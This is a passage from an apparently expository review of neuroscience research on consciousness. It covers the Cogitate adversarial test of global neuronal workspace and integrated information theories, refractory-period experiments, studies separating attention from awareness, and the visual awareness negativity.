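| fMRI, average activity | Blood supply to hundreds of thousands of neurons, over seconds | A large rise or fall shared across a region |
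| fMRI, patterns of activity | Differences between neighbouring patches a few millimetres wide | A signal that varies from patch to patch |
| Large implanted electrodes | Fast activity in about 3 to 5 mm of cortex | A shared change at the recorded sites |
| Microelectrodes | Firing of neurons within about 0.05 to 0.2 mm | A change in the neurons sampled |

A method that can detect a signal in principle may still miss it in a particular experiment, so it helps to check whether it finds something known to be there. *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness* (2024) used a classifier to tell from fMRI patterns whether clearly seen pictures showed living or non-living things. The classifier was right 50.7 per cent of the time with activity from a frontal region, no better than guessing. But it reached only 52 per cent with activity from visual cortex, which certainly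 represents what people see, so the frontal result is very weak evidence that the region lacks this information.

Single-neuron recording, the most sensitive method, has hardly been tried on this question in people. Stockart and colleagues list no study that used it in the human prefrontal cortex without a report. The closest is Pereira and colleagues' *Evidence accumulation relates to perceptual consciousness and monitoring* (2021), in which one patient with a microelectrode array in the parietal lobe received faint vibrations on the skin. The researchers isolated 368 probable neurons across experiments with immediate reports, delayed reports and no reports. Some neurons distinguished felt from unfelt vibrations, and activity still followed the strength of the vibration when the patient made no report. Larger electrodes had detected no such signal in parietal cortex during the passive run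 with faces. The comparison suggests that larger electrodes may be too coarse, although it relies on one patient, and the stimuli and the sense involved also differed.

Positive results in frontal cortex are just as hard to interpret. In *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision* (2025), researchers trained a classifier on fMRI data from trials in which people consciously saw a picture. The classifier could then identify the category of pictures that people had not consciously seen, using activity from prefrontal as well as visual and parietal cortex. *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli* (2021) reports a similar result for lateral frontal cortex. Information about a picture can therefore reach the frontal lobes without the person becoming aware of the picture, so finding that information there does not show awareness, whether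 or not the experiment asks for a report.

The theories also differ in the role they give the frontal lobes. Some higher-order theorists hold that prefrontal cortex contains only a pointer, a signal that picks out a representation in sensory cortex without copying it. On that view, failing to distinguish faces from houses in frontal activity does not test the theory. The theory also neither requires nor rules out the brief prefrontal signal for picture category reported in the Cogitate Consortium's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). But a pointer should still differ between seen and missed faces, and the 29-patient experiment used a classifier to look for this difference.

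## The Cogitate experiment with clearly visible images

The brief prefrontal signal for picture category comes from an experiment that supporters of two rival theories, global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) and integrated information theory (IIT), designed together. The Cogitate Consortium tested both theories on the same recordings from 256 people.

### Predictions fixed in advance

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of competing theories agree on an experiment for which the theories predict different results. They write down the predictions, and what each result would mean, before anyone collects data. Before the Cogitate experiment, researchers had mostly tested each theory separately, and a survey of the literature suggested that the results depended heavily on the methods a team chose.

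Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, two years before the results. Stanislas Dehaene represented GNWT, and Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi represented IIT. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. The theorists named the brain areas where their predictions should hold, and their main disagreements were over three questions.

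| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity show what the person sees? | Best in posterior cortex, with nothing gained by adding prefrontal cortex (PFC) | In PFC as well as posterior cortex |
| How long does the activity last? | In posterior cortex, as long as the experience | In PFC, a burst 0.3 to 0.5 s after the picture appears and another after it disappears |
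| Which areas synchronise? | Category-selective areas with early visual areas, throughout | Category-selective areas with PFC, briefly |

The consortium also set the criteria for passing. GNWT would pass the first test if a classifier could decode from prefrontal activity both a picture's category, for at least one pair of categories, and its orientation, for at least one category. For IIT this test was "non-critical", because IIT concerns a system's causal power over itself, not what an outside observer can decode from it. A failure on this test would therefore have counted less against IIT than against GNWT.

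Two or three laboratories collected data with each method. The consortium used a third of the fMRI and MEG data to settle the details of its analyses, then ran them on the other two thirds. It had too little data from implanted electrodes to do the same. It had hoped for 50 patients with electrodes but had 34 when it wrote up the results, partly because of the pandemic, and it kept three whose performance fell slightly below the agreed standard.

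### Pictures that everyone sees

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* reports the results. Of the 256 participants, 120 had fMRI, 102 had MEG, and 34 were epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. The main results come from 73 people with fMRI, 65 with MEG and about 30 patients, because some participants were excluded and some data were set aside to settle the analyses.

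Participants looked at one grey picture at a time in the centre of a screen for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 s. Each picture showed a face, an object, a letter or a "false font", a made-up symbol that resembles a letter. Each category had 20 examples, which could face forwards, left or right.

At the start of each block, participants learned two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, and pressed a button whenever either appeared. The other faces and objects were then relevant to the task, because people had to check each one, while letters and false fonts were irrelevant. In other blocks, letters and false fonts were relevant and faces and objects were not. A picture's orientation and how long it stayed on screen never mattered for the task. Participants found about 97 per cent of the targets, and a surprise memory test in a separate experiment indicated that people had been conscious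 of the irrelevant pictures too.

Everyone could see every picture, so the experiment has no "unseen" trials and does not use the contrastive method. The consortium wanted to avoid that method because it confuses awareness with memory and decision-making, and wanted to make failures harder to blame on weak signals. If a person plainly sees a face and the proposed signal is missing, the signal is probably not necessary for seeing a face. But if the signal is present, the experiment can't show whether it also occurs when people miss the face.

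### What the picture was and which way it faced

The consortium trained classifiers on task-irrelevant pictures and tested them on task-relevant ones, and vice versa, so that a classifier could not succeed just by detecting the task. The table gives approximate accuracy for telling faces from objects (chance is 50 per cent) and for telling which way a face was turned (chance is 33 per cent).

| Method | Category, posterior cortex | Category, PFC | Orientation, posterior cortex | Orientation, PFC |
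|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | over 95% | 70% | 95% | no better than guessing |
| MEG | better than guessing | better than guessing | 75% | 35% |
| fMRI | 75% | 60% | 45% | no better than guessing |

The 35 per cent accuracy with MEG was reliably above chance, but MEG locates signals poorly, so some of the posterior signal may have leaked into the prefrontal estimate. The data from the implanted electrodes were five to nine times more likely if prefrontal cortex carried no information about orientation than if it did. The researchers also could not use prefrontal activity to tell apart individual pictures of the same category.

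Adding prefrontal activity to posterior activity did not improve the classifiers. IIT had predicted this, but so had GNWT, which holds that prefrontal neurons broadcast information without adding to it.

The category result seems to conflict with the 29-patient experiment with faint faces, in which a classifier using prefrontal activity failed when people made no report. But the Cogitate pictures were far easier to see, and participants were always looking for targets. Even when the targets were letters, they had to register that a picture was a face in order to ignore it, though they never had to register which way the face was turned. The results would therefore be much the same if the prefrontal cortex held only what the task requires. The consortium accepts that it cannot rule out some remaining influence of the task on the category result.

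Dehaene was not surprised that orientation and identity were hard to detect. Like Odegaard, Knight and Lau, he blames methods that average over prefrontal neurons with different preferences. He also doubts that people were aware of the orientation, since it was never relevant. The first explanation is reasonable, though only single-neuron recordings in people could test it fully. The second is harder to accept, because each face appeared alone at the centre of the screen for at least half a second, and a person who sees a face that clearly usually sees whether it is in side view, although nobody asked the participants whether they did.

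### Staying on, switching off

GNWT's prediction about duration follows from the idea that ignition updates the workspace. When a picture appears, the workspace ignites and takes in the new content. While the picture stays the same, the activity can die away because there is nothing to update, and temporary changes in the connections between neurons can preserve the information. When the picture disappears, the blank screen is new and should trigger another ignition. In IIT, by contrast, the physical substrate of an experience has to stay in the relevant state for as long as the experience lasts.

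The best evidence on duration came from high-gamma activity at the implanted electrodes. In posterior cortex, 194 of 657 sites responded to the pictures, and 25 stayed active for about as long as the picture was visible. Twelve of these, mostly in early visual areas, did so for every kind of picture, and the other 13 only for particular categories, mostly faces. Of 53 sites that responded selectively to faces, 8 stayed active throughout, while most of the others responded only when the face appeared.

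IIT passed this test because sustained information about any one feature of the picture was enough. The combined activity at the posterior sites distinguished faces from objects for the full 1.5 s. But information about which way a face was turned faded after about 0.5 s, although the face was still on the screen. Boly, Koch and Tononi suggest that small eye movements, which became more frequent after half a second, moved the image to different neurons in the early visual areas. This is plausible, but a similar problem could affect any test of sustained activity in those areas.

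In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 sites responded when a picture appeared, 99 of them to all categories and 24 to particular ones. None responded in the predicted way both when the picture appeared and when it disappeared. The same analysis found this pattern at 10 sites in the visual cortex, so the methods could detect it. When the researchers later searched without fixed time windows, they found one prefrontal site that responded to both events, but it responded after 0.15 s, earlier than GNWT had predicted.

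None of the preregistered models of duration fitted the MEG signals well, so the result depends mainly on electrodes implanted in patients. It is still clear to interpret, because if every new conscious content requires prefrontal ignition, and people consciously notice that a picture has gone, the prefrontal cortex should respond when the picture disappears.

### Did anyone notice the picture disappear?

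In the supplement to *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Dehaene argues that participants did not notice the pictures disappear. He says they were briefly aware of each picture and then turned their thoughts elsewhere before it vanished, since its disappearance would tell them nothing useful. The single prefrontal burst lasted about 200 ms however long the picture was shown. On his view, this is what GNWT predicts, because the burst lasted as long as people were conscious of the picture.

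This condition predates the results. The 2023 protocol predicted a second ignition only "if this offset is consciously detected". In his February 2026 lecture he adds that the second burst is "NOT a core prediction". But the consortium had agreed in advance that a missing second burst would challenge GNWT, and the experiment had no way to check whether people noticed the pictures disappear. Without that check, the condition meant that no result at the end of a picture could have counted clearly against the theory.

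Dehaene's reply also implies, surprisingly, that a person who looks at an isolated face for 1.5 s would, on many trials, stop being conscious of it after the first few hundred milliseconds. He accepts this and considers it naive to think that people are always aware of what is in front of their eyes. He cites inattentional blindness, but people in those experiments are busy with another task, whereas Cogitate participants had nothing else to look at.

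He also objects that activity in posterior cortex that lasts as long as the picture might be unconscious processing, which GNWT also predicts, because visual neurons go on responding selectively to pictures during general anaesthesia. The experiment had no trials on which people missed the pictures, so it cannot separate conscious from unconscious activity. The same objection applies to his own evidence. Other experiments have found information about unseen pictures in frontal cortex, so the prefrontal burst may also be partly unconscious, and the experiment cannot show that it is an ignition in his sense. The consortium designed its second experiment to include missed pictures.

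### Links between areas

IIT predicted that areas selective for faces or objects would stay synchronised in the gamma band with V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex, for as long as people saw the picture. GNWT predicted brief synchrony in the gamma or beta band between the selective areas and PFC. To test both predictions, the consortium had preregistered a measure of timing similar to the phase-locking value used in the older gamma studies.

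The synchrony results supported neither theory. Category-selective sites synchronised with V1 and V2, but only at 2 to 25 Hz and for less than 0.75 s, and most of this synchrony arose because the picture triggered responses in both places at once. The implanted electrodes showed no synchrony between the category-selective sites and PFC in the predicted period.

Boly, Koch and Tononi blame the recordings for the missing posterior synchrony:

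- Only 12 electrodes were in V1 and V2, compared with 472 in PFC, and few of the 12 stayed active during longer pictures.
- The plan had been to analyse only category-selective sites that stayed active throughout a picture. There were too few, so the consortium also included sites that responded briefly, which may have hidden lasting synchrony.
- The synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than gamma.

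The statistics support the first two points. The Bayes factor here expresses how much more likely the data are if there is no effect than if there is one, and for the missing gamma synchrony at the implanted electrodes it ranged from 1.15 to 4.9. At 1.15 the data hardly favour either possibility. The third point is weaker, because IIT's supporters had chosen the gamma band in advance on the theoretical grounds that it is closely linked to neuronal firing. The low-frequency synchrony the researchers found was brief, so changing the frequency band would not by itself make the prediction succeed.

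After finding little with its first measure, the consortium tried dynamic functional connectivity, which tests whether signal strength at two sites rises and falls together. It is less sensitive to noise than measures of timing. With this measure, both face-selective and object-selective sites had brief gamma-band links with PFC in the period that GNWT had predicted, even when the pictures were irrelevant to the task. Object-selective sites also had links with V1 and V2, but only brief ones. In the fMRI data, the fusiform face area was more strongly connected with V1 and V2, the inferior frontal gyrus and part of the parietal lobe when people saw faces than when they saw objects. The object-selective area showed no such increase.

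Dehaene counts the prefrontal links as evidence of a broadcast. They fit his theory, GNWT, better than IIT, in which PFC has no necessary role. But the consortium turned to this measure only because the preregistered one had failed, so the links need a separate test. Two sites can also vary together because a third drives them both. Uneven electrode placement also favours GNWT, since the analysis of face-selective sites used 19 patients for links with PFC and only 4 for links with V1 and V2.

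### A tone to time the workspace

Dehaene's claim that people were only briefly conscious of the pictures can be tested with a delay called the psychological refractory period. *La temporalité du traitement conscient* (Dehaene, 2026) describes an experiment he published with Mariano Sigman in 2008. People compared a number with a reference and then judged the pitch of a tone that came 0 to 1,200 ms after the number. When the tone came soon after the number, they responded to the tone much more slowly. The brain's early response to the tone arrived on time, but the late positive wave was delayed.

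Workspace theorists explain this by saying that the workspace can hold only one content at a time, so the tone has to wait outside consciousness until the number has been processed. In a related experiment, people's estimates of how long they had taken on the second task did not reflect the delay, which suggests they did not know anything had been waiting.

In the doctoral thesis *Temporal crossroads*, Lepauvre (2025) tested this delay with the Cogitate pictures. Twenty-one people did the same picture task while judging whether a tone was high or low. The tone came 0, 116, 232 or 466 ms after a picture appeared or disappeared. Lepauvre predicted in advance that pictures would delay the response to the tone when they appeared, even if irrelevant, but not when they disappeared. In a second experiment, participants also estimated how long each decision had taken, and ten provided usable data.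 The table shows how much slower responses were at the shortest gap than at the longest, excluding targets.

| Event before the tone | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant picture appears | 120 ms | 140 ms |
| Irrelevant picture appears | 110 ms | 150 ms |
| Picture disappears after 0.5 s | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| Picture disappears after 1.0 s | 20 ms | 60 ms |
| Picture disappears after 1.5 s | 40 ms | 50 ms |

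The first prediction was right. Even a picture that required no response delayed the answer to the tone. In the usual model of the delay, it is

delay = *P*₁ + *C*₁ − *P*₂ − gap

as long as this is above zero. *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the times needed to perceive the picture and the tone, and *C*₁ is how long the picture occupies the bottleneck. If perceiving takes equally long for both, and no delay remains at the longest gap, an irrelevant picture occupied the bottleneck for about 110 to 150 ms. This is a rough average, but it is within the 100 to 200 ms that GNWT gives for ignition.

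The second prediction failed. People responded slightly more slowly to the tone when a picture that had been visible for 1.0 or 1.5 s disappeared, and in the second experiment this also happened with the shortest pictures. In his February lecture, Dehaene suggests that expectation might explain this, because a picture's disappearance could warn people that a tone is coming, and they would respond faster the longer they had to prepare. Lepauvre considered this explanation, but found that responses right after a long picture disappeared were about 30 ms slower than responses 466 ms after a picture appeared, when interference should have been small, so the disappearance seems to have slowed people down.

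The slowing apparently came from only some trials, so people may have noticed only some of the disappearances. This partly supports Dehaene's reply, because a prefrontal response on a small share of trials could be lost in the average. It does not support the stronger claim that people didn't notice the pictures disappear. The tones may also have made the end of a picture a more useful cue, and therefore easier to notice, than in the original experiment.

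The workspace explanation also requires participants to be wholly unaware of the delay, but they noticed part of it. At the shortest gap, their estimates of their response times to the tone rose by 30 to 40 ms, while their actual responses slowed by 140 to 150 ms. Most of the rise in their estimates occurred when the picture and tone came together, which may simply have confused people.

Lepauvre then reanalysed the recordings from the Cogitate patients. In recordings from the middle and inferior frontal gyri, faces and objects remained distinguishable for longer when the pictures were relevant. Relevant pictures had also interfered with the tone for slightly longer in the first tone experiment, but this difference did not recur in the smaller second experiment. Dehaene considers the delays and the prefrontal activity a close match, even numerically.

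*Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period*, the 2026 preprint of the study, concludes from these results that conscious access is transient, which does not necessarily mean that the experience is. If people were conscious of a picture for the full 1.5 s, and every conscious experience occupied the bottleneck for as long as it lasted, a tone played 466 ms into the picture would have to wait about a second to be processed. It did not, so either the experience of the picture had ended or people can go on seeing a picture without using the bottleneck. Workspace theorists choose the first explanation. Supporters of IIT, or of Lamme's recurrent processing theory, can choose the second, and ordinary life seems to favour them, since people do not feel that a picture vanishes when they answer a question about something else. Lepauvre accepts that the experiment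 cannot test this second explanation.

The study does show that irrelevant pictures briefly engage the same limited stage of processing that people use for decisions, whereas the end of a picture engages it weakly and not every time. In the conference abstract *How Does the Brain Sustain Visual Experiences*, Lepauvre, Engeser, Dehaene and colleagues write that the missing prefrontal response challenges GNWT if experience lasts as long as the picture is on the screen. The tone experiment gives a reason to doubt that assumption but does not disprove it.

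### What a failed prediction refutes

GNWT's core claim is that a content is conscious when a system broadcasts it widely. To predict a prefrontal burst when a picture disappears, researchers must also assume that the broadcasting network depends on PFC, that people notice the disappearance, and that the electrodes can detect the response. If the burst is missing, the core claim or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the result does not show which. Dehaene drops the assumption that people noticed. Another workspace theorist could drop the assumption about PFC and say that the broadcast takes place mainly in parietal and temporal areas, which GNWT already counts as part of the network.

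IIT can accommodate unfavorable results even more easily. It is built on φ (phi), a mathematical measure of integrated information, but nobody calculated φ for any participant's brain. IIT's supporters place consciousness mainly in posterior cortex because neurons there form dense, grid-like connections, which they think produce high φ. They describe much of PFC as a patchwork of separate columns, but allow that any prefrontal region with the right connections could be part of the substrate of consciousness. They could therefore accept a prefrontal correlate for some contents without giving up the theory.

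Boly, Koch and Tononi nevertheless read the results as support for their claim that posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness and the prefrontal cortex (PFC) is unnecessary. The experiment cannot show either, because the participants' PFC also responded to the pictures. Showing that posterior cortex is sufficient would require evidence that people still see when PFC is inactive.

The consortium follows the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a theory may survive a failed prediction by changing its details, but is in decline if it keeps making such repairs without predicting anything new. The two kinds of repair in this case differ by this standard. Dehaene's claim that people did not notice when pictures disappeared led to a new experiment with a definite prediction, which partly failed. The suggestion that posterior synchrony occurs at another frequency has not yet led to a comparable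 test in people, but researchers are repeating the Cogitate design in monkeys with many more electrodes over V1 and V2.

The results also bear on theories the experiment did not test. The missing orientation signal is also a problem for higher-order theories in which PFC supplies the content of experience, while recurrent processing theory shares IIT's success with sustained posterior activity. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* therefore argues that an adversarial test counts against a class of predictions rather than a single theory. IIT and GNWT each did worst on their most distinctive prediction, which was lasting synchrony within posterior cortex for IIT and a second ignition when the picture disappeared for GNWT.

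## Experiments that vary attention and awareness separately

Dehaene's reply to the Cogitate results was that people stopped being conscious of a picture once their thoughts turned elsewhere. This assumes that awareness follows attention. If it does, a signal that differs between seen and missed stimuli may be a signal of attention.

Attention is harder to control than the other confounds. Experimenters can stop asking for reports, keep the display identical and discard trials with eye movements, but a volunteer's attention drifts without any instruction, and these drifts affect whether she notices a face. Attention also changes the signals proposed as signatures. It enlarges the P1, strengthens gamma rhythms and adds negative waves at the back of the head at about 200 to 300 ms, where and when the VAN appears. Tallon-Baudry (2012) points out in *On the Neural Mechanisms Subserving Consciousness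 and Attention* that some laboratories use the attentional blink to study consciousness and others use it to study attention, so the same brain activity can count as a correlate of either.

### Four kinds of trial

The remedy is to vary attention and measure awareness in the same experiment. An arrow tells a volunteer to attend to the left or right of the screen. A faint pattern then appears on one side, and she reports whether she saw it. This gives a 2 × 2 design, in which the pattern is on the attended or unattended side and is seen or unseen. The table shows how three imaginary signals would behave, in arbitrary units.

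| What the signal follows | Attended, seen | Attended, missed | Unattended, seen | Unattended, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness only | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Attention only | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Awareness, but only with attention | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A signal has a main effect of awareness if it differs between seen and missed patterns on average, and a main effect of attention if it differs between attended and unattended ones. The interaction measures whether the effect of awareness depends on attention:

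(attended seen − attended missed) − (unattended seen − unattended missed)

It is zero for the signals in the first two rows and 3 for the signal in the last.

Tallon-Baudry relates such results to three models. In the gateway model, stimuli reach awareness through attention, so every correlate of awareness should depend on attention. In the reverse model, attention depends on awareness, so the signals of attention should differ between seen and missed stimuli. In her own "cumulative influence" model, attention and awareness are separate processes that both contribute to the decision to say "seen", so some signals should follow only awareness and others only attention.

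The design has a weakness that matters for all the experiments below. An arrow changes how much people attend to a place on average, so places described as "unattended" get less attention but still get some.

### Seeing without attending

In 2007 Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya argued that attention and consciousness are distinct brain processes and that each can occur without the other. Pictures that people cannot see can still draw their attention. Conversely, people busy with a difficult letter task at the centre of the screen can still tell whether a scene flashed at the edge contains an animal.

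Michael Cohen, Patrick Cavanagh, Marvin Chun and Ken Nakayama replied in 2012 that attention can occur without awareness, but awareness always requires attention. They argued that the letter task had left some attention for the scenes. Cohen and Nakayama had found that people often failed to notice even natural scenes when the competing task was demanding enough.

Whether awareness requires attention is hard to settle by behaviour alone, because anyone who sees a supposedly unattended scene may have attended to it a little. Unless researchers can measure attention independently of what people see, the claim that attention is necessary is nearly impossible to refute. Workspace theorists treat attention as a prerequisite for awareness, while in recurrent processing theory it only amplifies activity that is already sufficient for seeing.

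Researchers can use brain recordings to answer the narrower question of whether attention and awareness have separate signals. Separate signals would show that the two are different processes, as Koch and Tsuchiya held, but awareness might still depend on attention.

### Two gamma rhythms

Valentin Wyart and Catherine Tallon-Baudry published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2008. They recorded MEG while people attended to one side of the screen and faint striped patches appeared on either side, at a contrast where people noticed about half of them. Seen patches evoked more mid-frequency gamma activity than missed ones, whether or not people were attending to that side. Attention strengthened higher-frequency gamma activity for both seen and missed patches. Wyart and Tallon-Baudry later traced the awareness signal to the lateral occipital cortex, on the outer side of the visual cortex.

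This pattern fits the cumulative influence model. People still saw attended patches slightly more often, which the model explains by having both signals contribute to the decision. The gamma was also over the hemisphere opposite the patch, which an eye-movement artefact would not easily explain. But Perry's MEG experiment with threshold faces showed no such difference. He noted that many of his volunteers said "unseen" more often in the scanner than in the session that set their thresholds, so they may have changed what they counted as a face.

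The faint patches had evoked no measurable response in the first 200 ms, which left open whether attention helps determine which stimuli reach awareness at an earlier stage. *Early dissociation between neural signatures of endogenous spatial attention and perceptual awareness* (Wyart, Dehaene and Tallon-Baudry, 2012) therefore used masks. Twelve people were shown a striped patch for 17 ms, and a mask appeared 50 ms after it. They then judged the orientation of the stripes and said whether a patch had been there.

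- At about 100 ms, attention increased the response of the occipital cortex by the same amount for detected and missed patches. It did not make people detect more of them.
- From about 120 ms, activity over the temporal cortex opposite the patch differed between detected and missed patches, wherever people were attending.
- From 220 ms, activity over temporal and frontal cortex followed only what people said they saw.
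- When a patch appeared on the side people were not attending to, their attention shifted towards it sooner and more strongly if they detected it.

The last result suggests that awareness can direct attention as well as the reverse. Dehaene's authorship is notable because the paper reports a correlate of detection that does not depend on where people attend, whereas his theory holds that information enters the workspace through attention.

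The cue pointed to the correct side on 65 per cent of trials with a patch (52 of every 80), so people had good reason to keep some attention on the other side. Cohen and his co-authors could argue that this remaining attention was enough for seeing. The study shows that moving attention away need not change the awareness signal, but it did not test what happens with no attention at all. Twelve people is also a small sample for establishing that an interaction is absent, because an interaction is a difference between two differences and is noisier than either.

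### Visibility in the primary visual cortex

The same design gave conflicting results in the primary visual cortex (V1). Watanabe, Cheng and colleagues (2011) used fMRI and flashing masks in *Attention but not awareness modulates the BOLD signal in the human V1*. People could see the target when the mask went to the same eye, but not when it went to the other eye. Directing attention to the target changed the V1 signal, but changing the target's visibility had no statistically significant effect.

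The awareness effects reported earlier in V1 may therefore have come from attention, because people attend more to things they can see. Watanabe told RIKEN, the Japanese research institute, that three years earlier he would not have believed the result, and that the "Battle of V1" was probably not over. Koch was more confident in *Consciousness Does Not Reside Here*, writing that such experiments "put paid to the notion that consciousness and attention are the same".

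Two years later Yuval-Greenberg and Heeger (2013), in *Continuous flash suppression modulates cortical activity in early visual cortex*, used a similar design and found weaker V1 responses when the target was invisible. They attributed the disagreement mainly to the amount of data, since they had about 250 trials per condition and Watanabe's team had about 90. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so if the noise on each trial was the same, the error in the 2013 study would have been about 1.7 times smaller. That would raise an effect from 1.5 times its standard error, which is not significant, to 2.5 times, which is. The earlier result is best read as a failure to detect a modest effect.

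Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous flashing suppression of neural responses and population orientation coding*, recorded some 3,000 V1 neurons that respond to the orientation of stripes, in two awake monkeys. When one eye saw stripes and the other saw flashing masks, the masks reduced these responses by 84 per cent in one monkey and 61 per cent in the second. Neurons that preferred the eye that saw the flashes lost their orientation response entirely. The orientation of the stripes could still be decoded from the neurons' combined activity, using a classifier, with 82 and 90 per cent accuracy against a chance level of 8 per cent.

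Chen and colleagues compared stripes with and without a mask, while both fMRI studies showed a mask in every condition and changed only which eye received it, so these figures describe a different effect from the fMRI results. The fMRI design is also why the effect that Yuval-Greenberg and Heeger found does not show that V1 activity is a correlate of awareness. Moving the mask to the other eye makes the two eyes' signals compete, and those signals first meet in V1. The weaker V1 response may deprive later areas of the input they need, which would make V1 activity a prerequisite for seeing the target.

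### The visual awareness negativity

The VAN, the main successor to the P3b, has a much longer record. *New evidence and challenges in ERP and MEG correlates of consciousness* (Filimonov, Koivisto and Revonsuo, 2026) reviewed 53 vision studies published since 2020, of which 49 reported a VAN, three found none and one was inconclusive. Most located its source in the occipital cortex and the underside of the temporal lobe, although one combined EEG and fMRI study also linked it to the inferior frontal gyrus.

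Some evidence concerns what people experience as well as whether they notice anything. The VAN grows with people's ratings of how visible a stimulus is. A picture shown for 4.4 ms can evoke it, and a pattern shown for a second evoked a VAN that lasted about a second. Later waves may have overlapped with it, but if the result holds, the VAN lasts as long as the percept, as IIT's supporters expect of a correlate of consciousness.

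The count of 49 somewhat overstates the support for the VAN. Koivisto and Revonsuo had already favoured it in a 2010 review, and only seven of the 53 studies used a no-report design. But the three failures are not strong evidence against it. In one, the researchers measured the wave at unusual electrodes. In another, they counted people as "unaware" if they saw a face but missed its expression. In the third, the faces appeared at the edge of vision, where early waves are weaker.

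The inconclusive study, a five-delay masking experiment by Cohen and colleagues, is more troublesome because the posterior wave grew too early to match people's reports. Filimonov and colleagues reply that the recordings show a clear difference between the shortest delay and the others, so a VAN may have been present. But the wave had already grown when people still missed nearly every face, so it seems to follow the strength of the stimulus at least partly.

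### A negativity for each sense

Dembski, Koch and Pitts (2021), in *Perceptual awareness negativity*, extended the idea beyond vision. Sounds that people notice evoke an auditory awareness negativity, and noticed touches evoke a similar wave. Each appears over the cortex for that sense, roughly 100 to 300 ms after the stimulus. Dembski and colleagues proposed "perceptual awareness negativity" as a common name for these waves across the senses, and favoured them over the P3b as a signature of consciousness.

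Similar waves in other senses make it less likely that the VAN is peculiar to visual experiments, but they don't show that a single mechanism produces them all. Their shared negative sign is weak evidence for a single mechanism, because whether a wave is negative on the scalp depends partly on how the active cortex is folded. In one experiment in Filimonov and colleagues' review, people with a larger or earlier VAN did not tend to have a larger or earlier auditory wave. Attending to a sound also makes the early negative response to it larger, so the other senses raise the same problem as vision.

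### Awareness or attention

In Pitts's three-phase design, the VAN, unlike the P3b, appeared even when the stimuli people noticed were irrelevant to their task. But that design controls task relevance, which is only one influence on attention. After the second phase of the face experiment by Shafto and Pitts, many people who had at first missed the faces volunteered remarks such as "I can't stop noticing the faces". They detected the bright dots just as well as before, so the faces did not take much attention from the task. Still, the faces were now catching their attention, which might have caused any wave that appeared in that phase.

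Bola and Doradzińska (2021) argue in *Perceptual Awareness Negativity—Does It Reflect Awareness or Attention?* that the VAN and its relatives fail as correlates of awareness if unconscious stimuli that are striking or relevant to the task can evoke them, just as the P3b fails when it occurs without awareness. Masked targets that people can't report do evoke the N2pc, a negative wave at 200 to 300 ms on the side of the head opposite the location that drew attention. Filimonov and colleagues also list an experiment in which unseen fearful faces increased the negativity in the VAN's time window. Defenders of the VAN may be right that these are separate waves that overlap with it, but the only reliable way to separate them in scalp recordings is to vary attention and awareness independently.

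*Early electrophysiological correlates of perceptual consciousness* (Doradzińska and Bola, 2024) separated attention from awareness by reanalysing a masking experiment with emotional and neutral faces, which were relevant to the task in some conditions and irrelevant in others. The difference in brain activity between seen and missed faces depended both on how striking the face was and on whether it was relevant. For irrelevant faces, this difference was absent between 140 and 200 ms but present between 200 and 300 ms, though attention still changed its size in the later window.

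The early part may belong to the N170, the face-specific response, rather than to the VAN. The later part is the more important result. It only partly resembles the last row of the table above, because the awareness effect changed without attention but did not vanish. The change is not conclusive either, because people may see a face less clearly when they have no use for it, and a wave that follows clarity would then shrink.

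Since 2020, however, other researchers have reported VANs that did not depend on where people attended, when they expected the stimulus, or whether it mattered to the task. Doradzińska and Bola reply that in some of those studies the task did change the voltages in the VAN's time window. The two claims are compatible. If relevance makes the voltage 1 µV more negative for both seen and missed faces, the VAN, which is the difference between the two voltages, stays the same.

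Experiments have separated the VAN from task relevance, but not yet from attention. The evidence is strongest for the part after about 200 ms, which remains when attention is reduced. No experiment has shown that it remains when attention is absent, and none could if Cohen, Cavanagh, Chun and Nakayama are right that people see nothing without attention.

### Lines and faces

The VAN may also be more than one signal. Some researchers had linked it to awareness of simple features, such as lines and colours, and the P3b to awareness of what those features depict. Hense and colleagues' experiment allows a more direct comparison, because the same faint lines looked like nothing, lines or a face depending on what people knew.

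Compared with people who saw nothing, people who saw only lines showed a negativity at the very back of the head from 190 to 315 ms. In people who saw a face, the negativity started at the same time but spread over both sides of the head and lasted until 350 ms. Compared with seeing lines, seeing a face added a negative wave on the right side that began at about 233 ms and peaked at 334 ms. Awareness of a face therefore has its own early negative correlate, and the form of the negativity depends on what the person sees. Researchers who look for the VAN at one electrode in one fixed time window could miss it.

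The two groups that saw something rated its clarity at 6.1 and 7.0 out of 10. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups this small the test would miss a true difference of that size more than half the time, so the face may have looked clearer. Faces also attract attention, and the volunteers who saw one had been told to expect it. The counting scores do not settle whether the face drew more attention, because it could have done so without causing miscounts. Hense and colleagues recommend tracking eye movements and using other meaningful figures that are as striking as faces. The right-sided wave may also be specific to faces, which the right hemisphere does more to process, and not appear for a house or a tool.

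## Comparisons across masking, blink, rivalry and suppression

A volunteer can miss a face because the signal from her eyes is too weak, because her attention is elsewhere, or because she sees another picture instead. She reports "not seen" in all three cases, so the contrastive method groups the trials together. But her brain may process the missed face much further in one case than in another, so the difference in brain activity between seen and unseen trials can depend on why she missed it.

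### What differs between seen and unseen trials

Noorman, Stein and colleagues divide the techniques into two families in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* (2025). Perceptual techniques, such as masking and flash suppression, weaken the signal. Attentional techniques, such as the attentional blink, leave the signal strong but direct attention elsewhere. Workspace theory and recurrent processing theory suggest that a weak signal sets off little or no exchange between higher and lower visual areas, while a strong but unattended signal sets off that exchange without igniting the frontal and parietal network.

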